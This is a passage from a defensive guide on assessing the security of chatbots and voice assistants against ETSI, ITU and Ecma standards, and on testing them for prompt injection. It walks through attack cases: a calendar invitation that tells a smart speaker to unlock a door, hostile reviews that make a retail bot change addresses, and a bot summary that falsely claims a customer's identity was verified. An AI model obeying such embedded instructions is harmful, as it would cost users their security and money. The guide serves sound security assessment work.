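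Not every requirement gets all three checks. The assistant must tell the user if a security function it depends on, such as a fingerprint reader on the user's phone, becomes unavailable. The assessor assesses this requirement from documents alone, so a manufacturer could pass by describing the warning well, even if it never appears. An assessor who has the product could disable the function and see whether the warning appears, but the draft does not require this.

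### How the draft decides what needs protection

ETSI matches the strength of each protection to the possible harm and to how exposed the assistant is. It sorts the harm into low, medium and high impact classes. ETSI fixes some of these classes, with calendar entries and private audio rated medium for confidentiality and health data rated high. A function generally takes the highest class of the data it handles, so reading out the day's appointments is medium.

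Exposure depends on where the device is and how a request reaches it. The table shows the minimum strength of authentication (the check on who is asking) for three common cases.

| How the request arrives | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken to a device in a private home | None | Basic | Normal |
| Spoken to a device in a shared area of a house with several flats | Basic | Normal | Enhanced |
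| Sent over the internet | Normal | Enhanced | Enhanced |

A voice command that unlocks the front door is harder to classify. A command that controls another device takes the class of the function it controls, so unlocking by voice has the same class as unlocking the door any other way. But ETSI gives no class for a lock, and its guidance on choosing classes has scales for disclosure, loss, delay and tampering but none for functions whose use can cause harm. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the class, and would struggle to defend anything below "high" for a front door.

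It can also be unclear which class applies. A question about the weather seems low-impact because the answer is public, but the assistant has to record private audio to hear the question, and that is a medium-impact function. On a strict reading, the owner would need to authenticate before asking. The final version should settle this, because assessors could otherwise reach opposite verdicts on the same smart speaker.

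Manufacturers may also have a loophole, because the assistant has to support authentication only where its authorisation policy, which sets out who may do what, restricts permissions. According to a note, some assistants need not distinguish between kinds of user. A manufacturer could therefore claim that anyone in the house may open the door, so no authentication is needed. The requirement on default settings weakens that claim, because it calls for the strengths in the table with no exception for permissive policies.

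### Is a four-digit PIN enough?

For PINs and passwords, ETSI limits the probability that an attacker guesses correctly within a set time. The calculation is:

guessing probability = time × attempts per second ÷ number of possible PINs

In the draft's example, a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities. Each attempt takes three seconds, and after three failures the assistant refuses more for an hour. An attacker therefore gets three attempts every 3,609 seconds, or about 72 a day. The probability of guessing the PIN in one day is 86,400 × (3 ÷ 3,609) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0072.

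That passes at the Basic level, where the limit is 0.01 in a day. The same PIN fails by a wide margin at both higher levels, which have lower limits and longer periods.

| Level | Highest permitted probability | Four-digit PIN with the same waiting time | Shortest numeric PIN that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in 100 over a day | About 0.0072, passes | 4 digits |
| Normal | 1 in 1,000 over a month | About 0.22, fails | 7 digits |
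| Enhanced | 1 in 100,000 over a year | Enough attempts to try every PIN, fails | 10 digits |

The example PIN would therefore be adequate for hearing the calendar at home but not for opening the door. (The July text swaps the names "Normal" and "Enhanced" in two of these requirements. The assessment criterion for Normal confirms the one-month limit.)

Few people will say a seven-digit number every evening to unlock their front door. The manufacturer could instead block all further attempts after three failures. An attacker would then have a 3 in 10,000 (0.0003) chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, which is low enough to pass at Normal. However, any visitor could lock the family out by saying three wrong numbers.

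The formula also assumes that every PIN is equally likely, but many people choose 1234 or a birthday. The minimum PIN length is only a recommendation, and users may choose a weaker PIN if they confirm it after a warning. The figure of 0.0072 therefore applies to the mechanism as supplied, and the risk in a particular home may be much higher.

A more serious weakness of spoken PINs is that anyone in the room can record and replay them. At every level above Basic, ETSI requires protection against an attacker who intercepts a valid exchange and repeats it, so a spoken PIN that never changes seems to fail this requirement however long it is. A one-time code from the owner's phone is a better choice, and at the Normal level it may remain valid for up to 15 minutes.

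Voice recognition has the same problem. To reach Normal, it must accept a stranger in at most one of 20,000 attempts and reject the rightful user at most one time in ten. The criterion requires the assessor to determine these rates but does not specify whose voices to use or whether to include synthetic copies of the owner's. Even with ordinary voices, an assessor would need about 60,000 attempts by strangers, all unsuccessful, to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit on accepting strangers. Most assessors will probably have to rely on the manufacturer's data.

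Two Basic factors of different types can also add up to Normal if the assistant checks them within 30 minutes of each other. If those factors are a four-digit PIN and a voice match, someone who records the owner saying the PIN has captured both.

### Muting and recording lights

A smart speaker listens continuously for its wake word, the word or phrase that starts a request. ETSI does not require the speaker to signal that it is listening as long as it only checks sound for the wake word and stores nothing. When it starts to process the audio further, it must show a light or make a sound. A software-only assistant gives the signal on screen or, if it has no screen or other human interface, offers a way for other software to give it.

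Users must also be able to stop audio and video capture, for example with a camera cover or a switch that disconnects the microphone. If the assistant is a physical device, users can mute it through an app but can unmute it only with a control on the device itself. This is one of the draft's most useful rules for security because an attacker who has taken over the owner's account, or who controls the model through prompt injection, cannot turn the microphone back on remotely.

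The draft is less clear about when audio may leave the home. The assistant must not send captured sound over a public network before it has detected an event such as the wake word, but a note permits detection in several steps, with a rough check on the device and a more careful one in the cloud. If the rough check mistakes a word on television for the wake word, a few seconds of conversation go to the manufacturer. The light has to come on only when processing goes beyond event detection, and the draft leaves open whether the cloud check counts as event detection. The safer design turns the light on as soon as audio leaves the device. An assessor can test this by playing words that resemble the wake word and comparing the network traffic with the light.

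The manufacturer must also explain in plain language when the assistant captures, sends and stores audio, and for how long. The explanation should mention the second check in the cloud if there is one.

### Whether the draft covers prompt injection

The July draft does not name prompt injection in its input requirements or its list of threats, and its tests would probably miss it. Some of the general requirements are still broad enough to cover it.

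Clause 5.12 contains the two requirements on input, validation and sanitisation. Validation rejects anything that does not fit an expected pattern, such as a year of birth in the future. ETSI accepts that the pattern will be looser where the input serves a broad purpose, and requests in ordinary language are among the broadest inputs. Where validation cannot prevent an incident, the assistant must also sanitise the input by removing or altering the dangerous parts. The draft's example is software that strips database commands from text before storing it. This protects against SQL injection, an older problem in which the dangerous parts have a recognisable form.

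Suppose a stranger sends the owner of the smart speaker a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to unlock the front door. When the owner asks what is on the calendar today, the assistant reads the invitation and unlocks the door. An assessor could argue that the manufacturer failed to sanitise the invitation, because it is external input and it triggered an incident.

The test in clause 6.12.2 would not support that finding. The assessor confirms that a sanitisation mechanism exists, or that the manufacturer has explained why validation is enough, and then sends "common code injection patterns". The invitation contains no code, so an assistant could remove every database command, pass the test and still follow the invitation's instructions. The test would also need to include malicious instructions in ordinary language.

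Annex B, the draft's security analysis, lists 19 threats and rates the remaining risk as acceptable for all of them. None of them covers a model that misuses its own permissions after reading hostile text. The two closest are the misuse of a harmful function, which ETSI counters mainly with access control, and the exploitation of an implementation vulnerability, which it counters partly with validation and sanitisation.

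An assessor has a stronger argument under access control. The assistant has to authenticate whoever uses a harmful function before that function produces any output, and the required strength of authentication depends on how the triggering input arrives. If the invitation is the trigger, it arrived over the internet, and its sender would have to authenticate at the Enhanced level, which the stranger can't do. The manufacturer would reply that the trigger was the owner's question and that the assistant had recognised the owner's voice. The draft does not settle who is right.

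The attack opens the door if the assistant recognises the owner once and then trusts the whole conversation. If software outside the model demands a new code every time the door is unlocked, an owner who only asked about appointments has a good reason to refuse. A manufacturer that requires a new code each time satisfies either reading of the draft.

To check compliance with the ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, the assessor looks up the product's software components in a European vulnerability database or runs a vulnerability scanner. Both methods are good at finding outdated software libraries, but they are unlikely to reveal that an assistant follows instructions in calendar invitations, even if a researcher has already told the manufacturer.

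A smart speaker could therefore gain the presumption of conformity under the current text without being tested for prompt injection. The draft standard prEN 18282 would not normally fill this gap, because it is meant for high-risk AI. A buyer concerned about the security of their front door should also ask for the relevant AISVS checks.

### What the logs would show

Unlike the baseline, EN 304 631 sets a minimum period for keeping logs, which depends on the assistant's most serious function. The assistant must be able to keep each record for at least 7 days if that function is medium-impact, or 28 days if it is high-impact. The 28-day minimum would probably apply to a speaker that opens a door. It would probably also apply to any assistant that lets someone change users' permissions, because tampering with permissions is high-impact.

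However, instead of keeping a record for the set period, a high-impact assistant may delete it once it has created 1,000 newer ones, or after warning the user about the deletion. A single spoken request can produce at least five records, for authentication, access to a function, and the capture, transmission and storage of audio. A household that makes 50 requests a day would reach 1,000 records in four days. If an attacker opened the door while the family was on a week's holiday, the records of the attack could be gone before they returned.

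The records would also leave out the most important evidence, which is the invitation. They would show that someone authenticated and that the assistant used the lock, but ETSI does not require the assistant to record the text it had read. Storing identifiers of the documents the assistant reads, as ETSI's guide suggests for chatbots, would solve this with little effort.

Users must be able to turn logging off, because the Act includes an opt-out. This protects people who do not want a history of their home life, but it also lets whoever controls the settings hide what they did. Another requirement partly offsets this by giving every user access to records that affect their own privacy, such as when the assistant captured or sent their voice. A lodger could then find out that the speaker had been recording, but only if logging was left on.

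### Messaging channels

Channel standards deal with the network between a bot and its users, such as the patients who reach the hospital's booking bot through a messaging app. The International Telecommunication Union's *Security requirements for 5G messaging service* (2023), Recommendation X.1817, has been in force since September 2023. 5G messaging is a successor to text messaging. Mobile operators run it, and businesses can offer chatbots through it. The Recommendation would be relevant if the hospital used 5G messaging, which is a different service from an internet company's messaging app.

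Securing a chatbot on any messaging network starts with the identity of its server. A patient messaging a hospital's chatbot, for example, sees a name and perhaps a logo, both of which a fraudster could copy. With server authentication, the network checks a credential, such as a certificate, before letting a server send messages under the hospital's name. Without it, a fraudster's server could send patients an appointment reminder that asks them to "confirm" their date of birth and insurance number. An assessor can test this by trying to connect with an expired credential and to register a name one letter different from the hospital's.

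Server authentication proves where a message came from, but the message can still be harmful. If an attacker manipulates the real booking bot through prompt injection, its replies still come from the right server with a valid credential, so patients may trust them more.

The channel also gives only weak evidence that the sender is the patient. A message from a registered phone number shows that the sender has the phone or the account, but the sender could be a partner or a child. The hospital has to decide what the bot may reveal on that basis. It could let anyone with the phone confirm the time of an appointment, and require a login before the bot names the department. Encryption on the network does not affect this decision, because the bot has to read the message to answer it.

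### A reference design for customer service

The ITU also has a newer document that is closer to the retailer's business, Recommendation Q.4180, which covers automated customer service systems that use AI. The ITU approved it on 29 April 2026 and published it on 16 July, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for AI-enabled automated customer service systems*. The recommendation is voluntary and mainly describes an architecture, including the user interface, language processing, dialogue management, a knowledge base, and links to the company's other systems.

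CADE summarises the security content as protecting user information, controlling access to customer data and securing communications. These aims are sensible but so general that a retailer could agree with all of them and still run an order lookup that accepts any order number. The architecture is probably more useful to an assessor, who can go through its parts and ask which company runs each one and what is checked between one part and the next.

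The other standards mostly omit the transfer of a conversation from a bot to a human. Suppose an attacker gets the retailer's bot to write in its summary that the customer has proved their identity and is owed 400 euros. The bot's limit of 50 euros no longer prevents the loss, because the employee who reads the summary can pay more. The retailer should pass on the login status from the session, mark the bot's summary as unverified, and make staff repeat the checks for any large refund. A tester can attempt this attack with a cooperative employee and a test account.

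Q.4180 also recommends monitoring performance and evaluating the accuracy of answers. That could help the retailer notice if the bot starts to misstate the returns policy. But good accuracy figures are not evidence that the bot can resist attacks, because a hostile review that affects one conversation in 10,000 would barely change them.

### Links between assistants

Software assistants may soon talk to each other on a customer's behalf. A smart speaker could ask a retailer's bot where a parcel is, and that bot could ask the courier's. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) is a common way for such agents to exchange messages in ordinary language. Its security rules are in ECMA-434, *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), from Ecma International, an industry body that writes technical standards.

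Each profile is a set of mandatory security requirements for an agent that uses the protocol. Using NLIP is voluntary, but anyone who claims to conform to it must also conform to ECMA-434. If the courier advertises an NLIP-conformant bot, the retailer can ask which profile the bot meets and request the test results.

Ecma International's requirements don't cover how to implement them or anything inside the underlying model, so two agents can both conform even though one is much easier to manipulate. For example, a stranger could fill a delivery note with hostile instructions, which the courier's bot reads and passes to the retailer's bot. Even if the link proves that the message came from the courier and wasn't altered on the way, the instructions arrive intact.

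The retailer should treat text from another company's agent like a customer review, whatever certificate comes with it. Its back end could accept only a parcel number and a status from the courier's bot, and discard the rest. This loses much of the flexibility of a natural-language link, but a few fixed values are usually enough to describe a parcel's status.

Permissions are harder when the other agent acts for a customer. If the speaker requests a refund, the retailer needs to know which customer the speaker represents and whether that customer has authorised refunds or only questions about parcels. The retailer can't learn either from the identity of the speaker's software. The customer could log in to the retailer's site once and grant the speaker a limited permission, such as read-only access to order status for 30 days. The retailer's back end would check that permission on every request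 and send anything beyond it, including refunds, to the customer for confirmation.

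## Assessing a deployed bot step by step

An assessor judges one particular bot against a list of requirements. The assessor first establishes what the bot consists of, who supplies its parts and what could go wrong, then decides which requirements apply and who has to meet each one. Gathering evidence should wait until this is done, because an assessor who starts with it tends to collect whatever the operator has ready, which is mostly policy documents. The remaining steps are giving verdicts, repairing the failures and recording the risk that remains.

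### ETSI's assessment document and what to use without it

The baseline, ETSI's EN 304 223, refers to TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI", for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the baseline's provisions. In January 2026, the trade association techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. *TC SAI*, the web page of the ETSI committee responsible, did not feature the document in July, but the page shows only a selection, so an assessor should check ETSI's catalogue for it before starting work.

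ETSI lists TS 104 216 as an informative reference in the baseline, so conformity does not require it. Even once it is available, an assessor may use another method unless TS 104 216 is specified in a contract.

ETSI's baseline security standard for connected consumer products has a companion specification, TS 103 701, which sets out a method for assessing a product against it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says the method makes test results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. Without a shared method for chatbots, two competent assessors can apply the same provision to the same chatbot and disagree, and a buyer cannot tell which assessor was stricter.

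Assessors don't yet share a method, so they have to write their own criteria. They can borrow checks for the application itself from AISVS, and for the rest they can adapt the three kinds of assessment in ETSI's draft for home assistants.

The assessor should write each criterion before seeing the evidence. For the asset inventory, the criterion might be that every outside service seen in a week of the back end's network traffic is listed. An assessor who writes the criterion afterwards will be tempted to fit it to what the retailer has. Including the criteria in the report lets a reader who would have set a stricter one see what difference it makes.

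Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight* notes that the UK government has a self-assessment form for its Software Security Code of Practice. That code covers ordinary software, so the form could help with the back end, but the retailer would have to add the system prompt, retrieval and tools to it. If the retailer publishes its self-assessment, it should give the date, the version of the bot, the criteria and every requirement it failed or left out, because a buyer can't check a bare statement that the chatbot was assessed against EN 304 223. The retailer can withhold the details of a weakness until it has fixed it.

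ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a general method for assessing AI systems continuously. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, and it isn't tied to the baseline's provisions. The retailer can adopt the basic idea with little effort by running, every night, the checks that need no human judgement, such as whether order lookup rejects a stranger's order number.

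### Fixing the boundary and the version

A chatbot's behaviour depends on the back end's code, the system prompt, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tool definitions and any filter settings. The assessor should record a version or date for each, because changing any one of them can change a test result.

The model needs particular care because some model companies offer a general name, such as "latest", that they can point to a new model whenever they choose. If the retailer's back end requests the model by that name, the bot may change after the assessor tests it, even if the retailer changes nothing.

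The assessor can find the boundary by asking what could alter the bot's answers or actions. The customer reviews belong inside it, although another team runs them, because their text reaches the model. The screen staff use to take over a conversation also belongs inside if they can pay refunds from it. The retailer does not control the model itself or the payment company's systems, so the assessor examines the connections to them and leaves the rest to the suppliers.

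If the assessment takes two weeks and the retailer edits the system prompt on the fourth day, the results from the first three days describe the earlier version of the bot. The simplest solution is to freeze changes until the assessment ends. If the retailer can't wait that long, it should log each change so that the assessor can repeat the affected tests.

The report should also state which version of the standard was used. This matters in the UK, where the government plans to update its code of practice to match the European Standard. A contract that refers only to "the UK AI code" could mean the text before or after that update.

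### Assets, data flows and threats

The baseline requires the retailer to keep an inventory, but an assessor should check it against what the bot actually uses. The back end's outgoing network traffic shows this, as do the accounts department's records, since outside services usually send invoices. If an invoice mentions a translation service that the inventory omits, the inventory doesn't meet the baseline and the assessor has another supplier to consider.

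The next step is to diagram how data moves through the bot and label each flow with who can put text into it. For the retailer, customers write messages, reviewers write reviews and employees write help pages. Couriers may write delivery notes, and if other companies sell through the site, they write their own product descriptions. These last two sources are easy to overlook because people don't usually think of couriers or outside sellers as users of the chatbot.

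A threat is most useful to the assessor when it is written as one sentence that names the attacker, the way in, the action and the loss. An assessor can turn "A reviewer hides an instruction in a review, the bot changes a delivery address, and a customer loses a parcel" directly into a test, but "prompt injection" alone is not specific enough.

Rough figures help rank the threats. Suppose the bot fetches reviews of one popular kettle in 200 conversations a month, and one in ten of those customers has an order that has not yet shipped. A single hostile review puts about 20 parcels a month at risk, or 1,200 euros at 60 euros each, and nothing stops an attacker from posting more. A leak of the bot's instructions about tone would cost the retailer almost nothing, so preventing it is less urgent.

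### Which requirements apply, and who answers for them

The assessor now goes through the standard and marks each requirement as applicable or not, justifying each "not applicable" with a fact about the bot. For instance, ETSI requires developers who offer an API to outside customers to protect the AI system against attacks through that API. The retailer offers no such API, so the requirement doesn't apply. It helps to add what would reverse the decision, such as the retailer later letting smart speakers query its bot directly.

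Some provisions are conditional, and the assessor has to judge first whether the condition is met. Under 5.2.3-2, operators who use a model or component that is not well documented or secured "shall" be able to justify the choice in writing. Before marking this as not applicable, the assessor needs to check that the model's documentation is good enough. If it isn't, the retailer also needs a risk assessment and compensating controls, and has to share its justification with end-users.

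The assessor then assigns each applicable requirement to the operator, the developer or a supplier. Where the retailer holds several of these roles, the assessor should also record the name of a person to contact. Many requirements need evidence from both sides of the API.

| Subject | What the retailer can show | What only the model company can show |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages | What the back end sends, and what the privacy notice tells customers | How long the company keeps the text, who can read it and whether it trains models on it |
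| Model version | Which version the back end requests | What changed between versions |
| API key | Where the key is, who can read it and what spending limit applies | How the company detects and blocks a stolen key |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Tests of the whole bot | How the company tested the model before release, and the results |
| Incidents | Who receives an alert and how they switch off a tool | How quickly the company warns customers about a breach |

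A small customer has little power to make the model company provide the information in the right-hand column. If the customer sends a questionnaire with 191 entries, the company will probably reply with a link to its website. Five precise questions, one for each row, are more likely to get answers, and some of those answers may already be in the public documentation. The assessor should save a dated copy of any page used as evidence, because the supplier can change it.

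The hospital negotiates its contract, so it can also demand a named security contact and the right to send in its own testers. It should do so before signing, because the software company has less reason to agree afterwards.

An operator does not automatically fail the baseline if a supplier refuses to answer, because ETSI provision 5.1.3-3 only recommends that operators obtain assurance that outside parties can deal with the risks those parties are responsible for. The operator's own due diligence is mandatory, however, and the refusal belongs in the due diligence record, along with the reason for using the supplier anyway.

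### Gathering evidence

Evidence about a chatbot's security comes mainly from configurations, contracts, logs, interviews and tests, which prove different things. A configuration shows how the bot is set up today, and a contract shows what someone has promised. Logs show what happened, if the bot records the right events. Interviews show whether people know the procedure they should follow. A test shows what the bot does when someone tries something specific.

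A claim about how the bot behaves needs a log or a test to support it. A sentence in the design document saying that refunds stop at 50 euros shows only what the designer intended. For important requirements, at least one piece of evidence should come from a source the responsible team does not control, such as the payment company's records.

Much of this material may already exist. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects the baseline to make audit evidence easier to produce because it builds on existing secure software practices. The retailer can reuse its access lists, supplier contracts and code reviews if they cover the bot.

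The assessor, not the retailer, should choose which records to examine. Even then, a sample can miss problems. Suppose 8 of a month's 800 refunds don't match any purchase by the customer who received them. A random sample of 60 refunds has about a 47% chance of including at least one of the eight. A short script that compares all 800 refunds with the order database would find all eight and take less time than reading 60 refunds by hand.

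### The live bot or a copy

The tester should attack the bot's tools on a copy of the bot that uses test accounts and pretend money. On the live bot, a successful attack could issue a real refund or send a real parcel to the wrong place. A copy also lets the tester try attacks that might stop the bot from working.

A copy of the deployed bot can differ from the original in ways nobody has noticed. It may have last month's system prompt, a filter that a developer switched off to save money, or 50 sample reviews instead of 200,000. Before testing, the assessor should compare the two configurations line by line and list the differences in the report. A database with very few reviews is a particular problem because a search is much more likely to return a hostile review.

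A few harmless checks are still worth running on the live bot. The tester can confirm that the filter is on, that limits on message length work and that a test conversation appears in the log. A planted review needs care, since the bot could retrieve it while talking to real customers. The tester should attach it to a product that the public can't see, and its hidden instruction should at most make the bot use an odd word such as "marmalade".

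The retailer should also check the model company's terms and warn the company about the tests if necessary. A tester looks like an attacker to the model company, and an automatic block on the account would take the bot offline for all customers.

### Verdicts, repairs and remaining risk

Four verdicts are enough for most purposes: met, not met, not applicable and not verified. Adding "partly met" would obscure which part of a requirement failed.

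To rate a failure, the assessor can estimate how much an attacker could take before someone stops the attack, and how many other controls would have to fail for the attack to succeed. A weakness that a customer can exploit alone through the chat window ranks above one that also requires a stolen password.

The best repair is usually in the back end. For example, if the bot accepts a false claim about a purchase, adding "always check the purchase" to the system prompt is not enough. After the repair, the assessor repeats the failed test and tries a variation on it, because developers sometimes block only the exact example in the report.

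Some risk will remain, and someone has to accept it in writing. That person should have authority over the money or the customers at stake, which normally rules out the bot's developer. The retailer's entry might read: "A hostile review can make the bot give wrong advice about a product. It cannot reach the refund or address tools. The head of customer service accepts this risk until 30 June 2027, or until the bot gets a new tool." The end date matters because the bot and the attacks on it will change.

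### The retailer's assessment

The table is an illustration. It applies ten provisions of the ETSI baseline to the imaginary retailer, with invented findings.

| Requirement | Who answers | Evidence | Verdict | Repair or next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets and connections (5.2.1-1) | Retailer | Network traffic and invoices reveal a translation service that the inventory omits | Not met | List the service and carry out due diligence on it |
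| Limit permissions to what the function needs (5.1.2-6) | Retailer | Order lookup refuses a stranger's order, but its database account can read every customer's payment history | Not met | Restrict the account to the fields that order lookup needs |
| Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5) | Retailer | The plan includes a switch for refunds. In an exercise, the refund button disappears but the back end still pays | Not met | Move the switch into the back end and repeat the exercise |
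| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Retailer | The assessor reconstructs five test refunds from the log | Met | None |
| Tell users before updating the model (5.2.3-4) | Retailer, with notice from the model company | The back end requests the "latest" model, which can change without notice | Not met | Request a dated version and announce changes in the chat window |
| Tell users how and where their data is used and stored (5.3.1-1) | Retailer and model company | The privacy notice says chats stay with the retailer. The supplier's terms allow 30 days' storage | Not met | Correct the notice |
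| Tailor AI security training to people's roles (5.1.1-1.1) | Retailer | Course records, and interviews with two employees who take over chats and know to check the bot's summary | Met | None |
| Document how public training data was obtained and used (5.2.4-2) | Model company | Its documentation names only broad kinds of source, and it declines to say more | Not verified | Record the risk and ask again when the contract comes up for renewal |
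| Protect an API offered to outside customers (5.2.2-2) | Retailer | Configuration and contracts show no such API | Not applicable | Reconsider if other companies' assistants connect |
| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Retailer, with test data from the model company | Attack tests still to come | Open | Agree on forbidden results and limits, then test |

The retailer's incident plan met the requirement on paper but failed in practice. It listed the people on duty with their telephone numbers, and was meant to let them turn off refunds within five minutes. The retailer had tested the switch only by checking that the refund button disappeared from the chat window. With refunds switched off, the assessor sent a refund call to the back end, as an attacker who controlled the model could, and the back end still paid the refund.

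The retailer should repair this failure first. If an attacker found a way to obtain a 50-euro refund every minute, a five-minute attack would cost 250 euros. If nobody could stop the attack from nine on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, it would cost 180,000 euros. The excessive database permissions could expose far more customers, but an attacker would first have to get past an ownership check that currently works.

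"Not met" seems the better verdict on model updates, though it is open to dispute. The provision requires operators to announce their "intention" to update a model, and the retailer could argue that it had no such intention because the model company made the change. But the retailer chose a name that lets the model change at any time, and if its argument succeeded, the duty would mean very little for operators that rent their models.

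Whether the training data requirement is met depends wholly on the model supplier. The assessor doesn't know what the supplier's records contain, so the verdict is "not verified" rather than "not met". The retailer can show only that it asked the supplier about the data, that it considered other suppliers, and that its refund and address checks would still work if the model turned out to be poisoned.

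### Who should carry out the assessment

The retailer's own staff know where the old code is and whom to ask about it. They can also repeat the checks every month at little cost. But they tend to share the assumptions of whoever built the bot. In the example, the team that designed the refund switch also took a missing button as proof that the switch worked.

An outsider is more likely to question that, but may know little about the standard. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, questioned 50 companies that sell AI security services. Of these, 86% had heard of EN 304 223, but only 45% reported detailed awareness of it. About half referred to the standard or the UK code when creating or selling their services. The companies reported their own awareness, and the sample isn't statistically representative,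 so the true level of knowledge could well be lower.

DSIT also found that penetration testing was among the three most common services for every part of the UK's AI code, and that AI security services were less standardised than those for other software. A penetration test would probably find the broken refund switch if the plan were in its scope. It would not normally find the wrong privacy notice or the missing supplier, since neither involves breaking into anything. A buyer should therefore ask for a sample report and a list of the provisions the work will cover.

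Independent assurance schemes are also appearing. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that the British standards body BSI launched several in October 2026, including one that covers the performance of language models. The retailer would need to check what "performance" includes, because a model can answer questions very well and still follow instructions in a hostile review.

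A mixed approach suits a business of the retailer's size. Its staff can prepare the inventory, collect contracts and run the routine checks, while an outside assessor chooses the samples, designs the attacks and gives the verdicts. The assessor should not be selling the filter or the repair work, since either would give it an interest in the result. The hospital has a stronger case for full independence, because a mistaken verdict there could harm patients who had no say in choosing the assessor.

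### Common errors and how to spot them

The most common shortcut is to use a supplier's certificate as evidence for the operator's own settings. The model company's certificate may cover its data centres, but it does not cover who at the retailer can read the API key or whether the refund limit works. If the evidence column lists only the supplier's documents for requirements that the retailer has to meet itself, nobody has examined the retailer's part.

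A requirement marked "not applicable" because it is "handled by the vendor" is also a warning sign, since the requirement still applies even when the vendor does the work.

With chatbots, unlike ordinary software, an assessor can make the mistake of relying on the bot's description of its own settings. A bot asked whether it stores conversations or which tools it has will usually give a fluent answer, but the model doesn't necessarily have access to its own configuration and may produce something that is only plausible. Screenshots of the chat window are good evidence of the answers customers get, but not of how the bot is configured.

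If the risk assessment, the incident plan and the training records all date from the week before the assessor arrived, the retailer probably wrote them for the assessment. They may still be accurate, and the assessor can quickly find out whether the plan is in use by interviewing someone who is supposed to follow it. A report without dates or version numbers is worse, because no one can tell which bot it describes.

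An entry of "updated the system prompt" in the repair column deserves scrutiny, especially if it appears repeatedly. This fix is quick and easy, but the next model update may undo it. A serious failure that involves a tool should have at least one repair outside the model.

Finally, some reports give a single score, such as "94% compliant", which doesn't show how serious the failures are. If the retailer met 47 of 50 requirements, the three failures could be a late training course, a missing date and an order lookup that accepts anyone's order number. Another retailer could get the same score by failing only on paperwork. A buyer should first ask for the list of failures.

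## Testing for prompt injection and deciding what counts as a pass

The retailer's assessment left open only whether its bot withstands adversarial attacks. A tester can estimate how often attacks of a stated kind succeed, and how far off that estimate might be. Twenty failed attacks would not settle the question, because the bot's replies vary and attackers can rephrase their messages.

### What a clean result shows

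Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The attack success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The table applies the calculation to 200 hostile conversations a month, which would be 1 in 200 of the retailer's 40,000.

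| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successful attacks a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 28 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

At a success rate of 1%, the retailer should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 successful attacks a month. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The true rate may be far below the 1% upper bound, but 300 attempts without a successful attack are too few to show that.

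Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chance of success. At a rate of 2% per try, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once. If success brings a 50-euro refund, each try is worth an average of 1 euro, much more than it costs to send a message automatically.

### Designing the attempts

The tester first writes down an observable forbidden result. "The back end changes a delivery address without a request from the customer" is better than "The bot follows hostile instructions", which is too vague, because the tester can check the order database to see whether the address changed. The tester also records cases where the model attempts the forbidden change and the back end blocks it. The customer loses nothing in these cases, but only one control stopped the attack.

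The tester next identifies the entry points, which for the retailer are the chat window, customer reviews, couriers' delivery notes and outside sellers' product descriptions. The tester then combines each with several classes of attack. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, lists ten, including disguised text, role play, emotional pressure, gradual persuasion over several messages and switching languages. In one test IMDA describes, a manufacturer's chatbot had guardrails that worked in English but failed in Chinese.

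Some combinations are impossible, since a back-and-forth conversation cannot take place through a review. If 20 remain, 15 wordings of each give 300. The tester should try each wording several times because the bot's replies vary, but three tries of each of the 300 wordings are not 900 independent attempts. If the bot responds to a given wording the same way every time, the extra tries add almost no information. A simple solution is to count wordings instead of tries, and to treat a wording as successful if it works in any of its three tries. If none of the 300 wordings succeeds, the upper bound is still about 1%, but it now applies to the share of wordings that work within three tries. Near-copies cause the same problem, so 15 wordings that differ only in the name of the kettle provide little more information than one.

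An overall rate can hide a weak entry point. If six of the 300 wordings succeed, the overall rate is 2%, but if all six were among the 75 that the tester placed in reviews, the rate for reviews is 8%. The report should therefore give a rate for each entry point, with its own upper bound. If none of the 75 wordings in reviews succeeds, the upper bound for reviews is still 3.9%.

The tester should also include genuine requests, because a bot that refuses every refund would have a perfect score against refund fraud but be useless to customers. IMDA suggests measuring how well an application performs its normal tasks with and without attacks.

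### Checking the grader

When a prompt injection tries to trigger a refund or an address change, the back end's records show whether it succeeded. Text is harder to grade. To find out whether the bot repeated a false returns policy, for example, testers have to check its answers, and they often use another language model to do this.

Such a grader makes mistakes, and an attacker's text can mislead both the grader and the bot. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automatic graders can be unreliable, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand. IMDA recommends that human experts check a sample of the grader's work.

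If successes are rare, though, a random sample of 100 answers that the grader marked as harmless may not include a single missed success. It is better to give the grader about 100 answers that people have confirmed as successes. The tester can produce them by instructing a copy of the bot to state the false policy in various ways.

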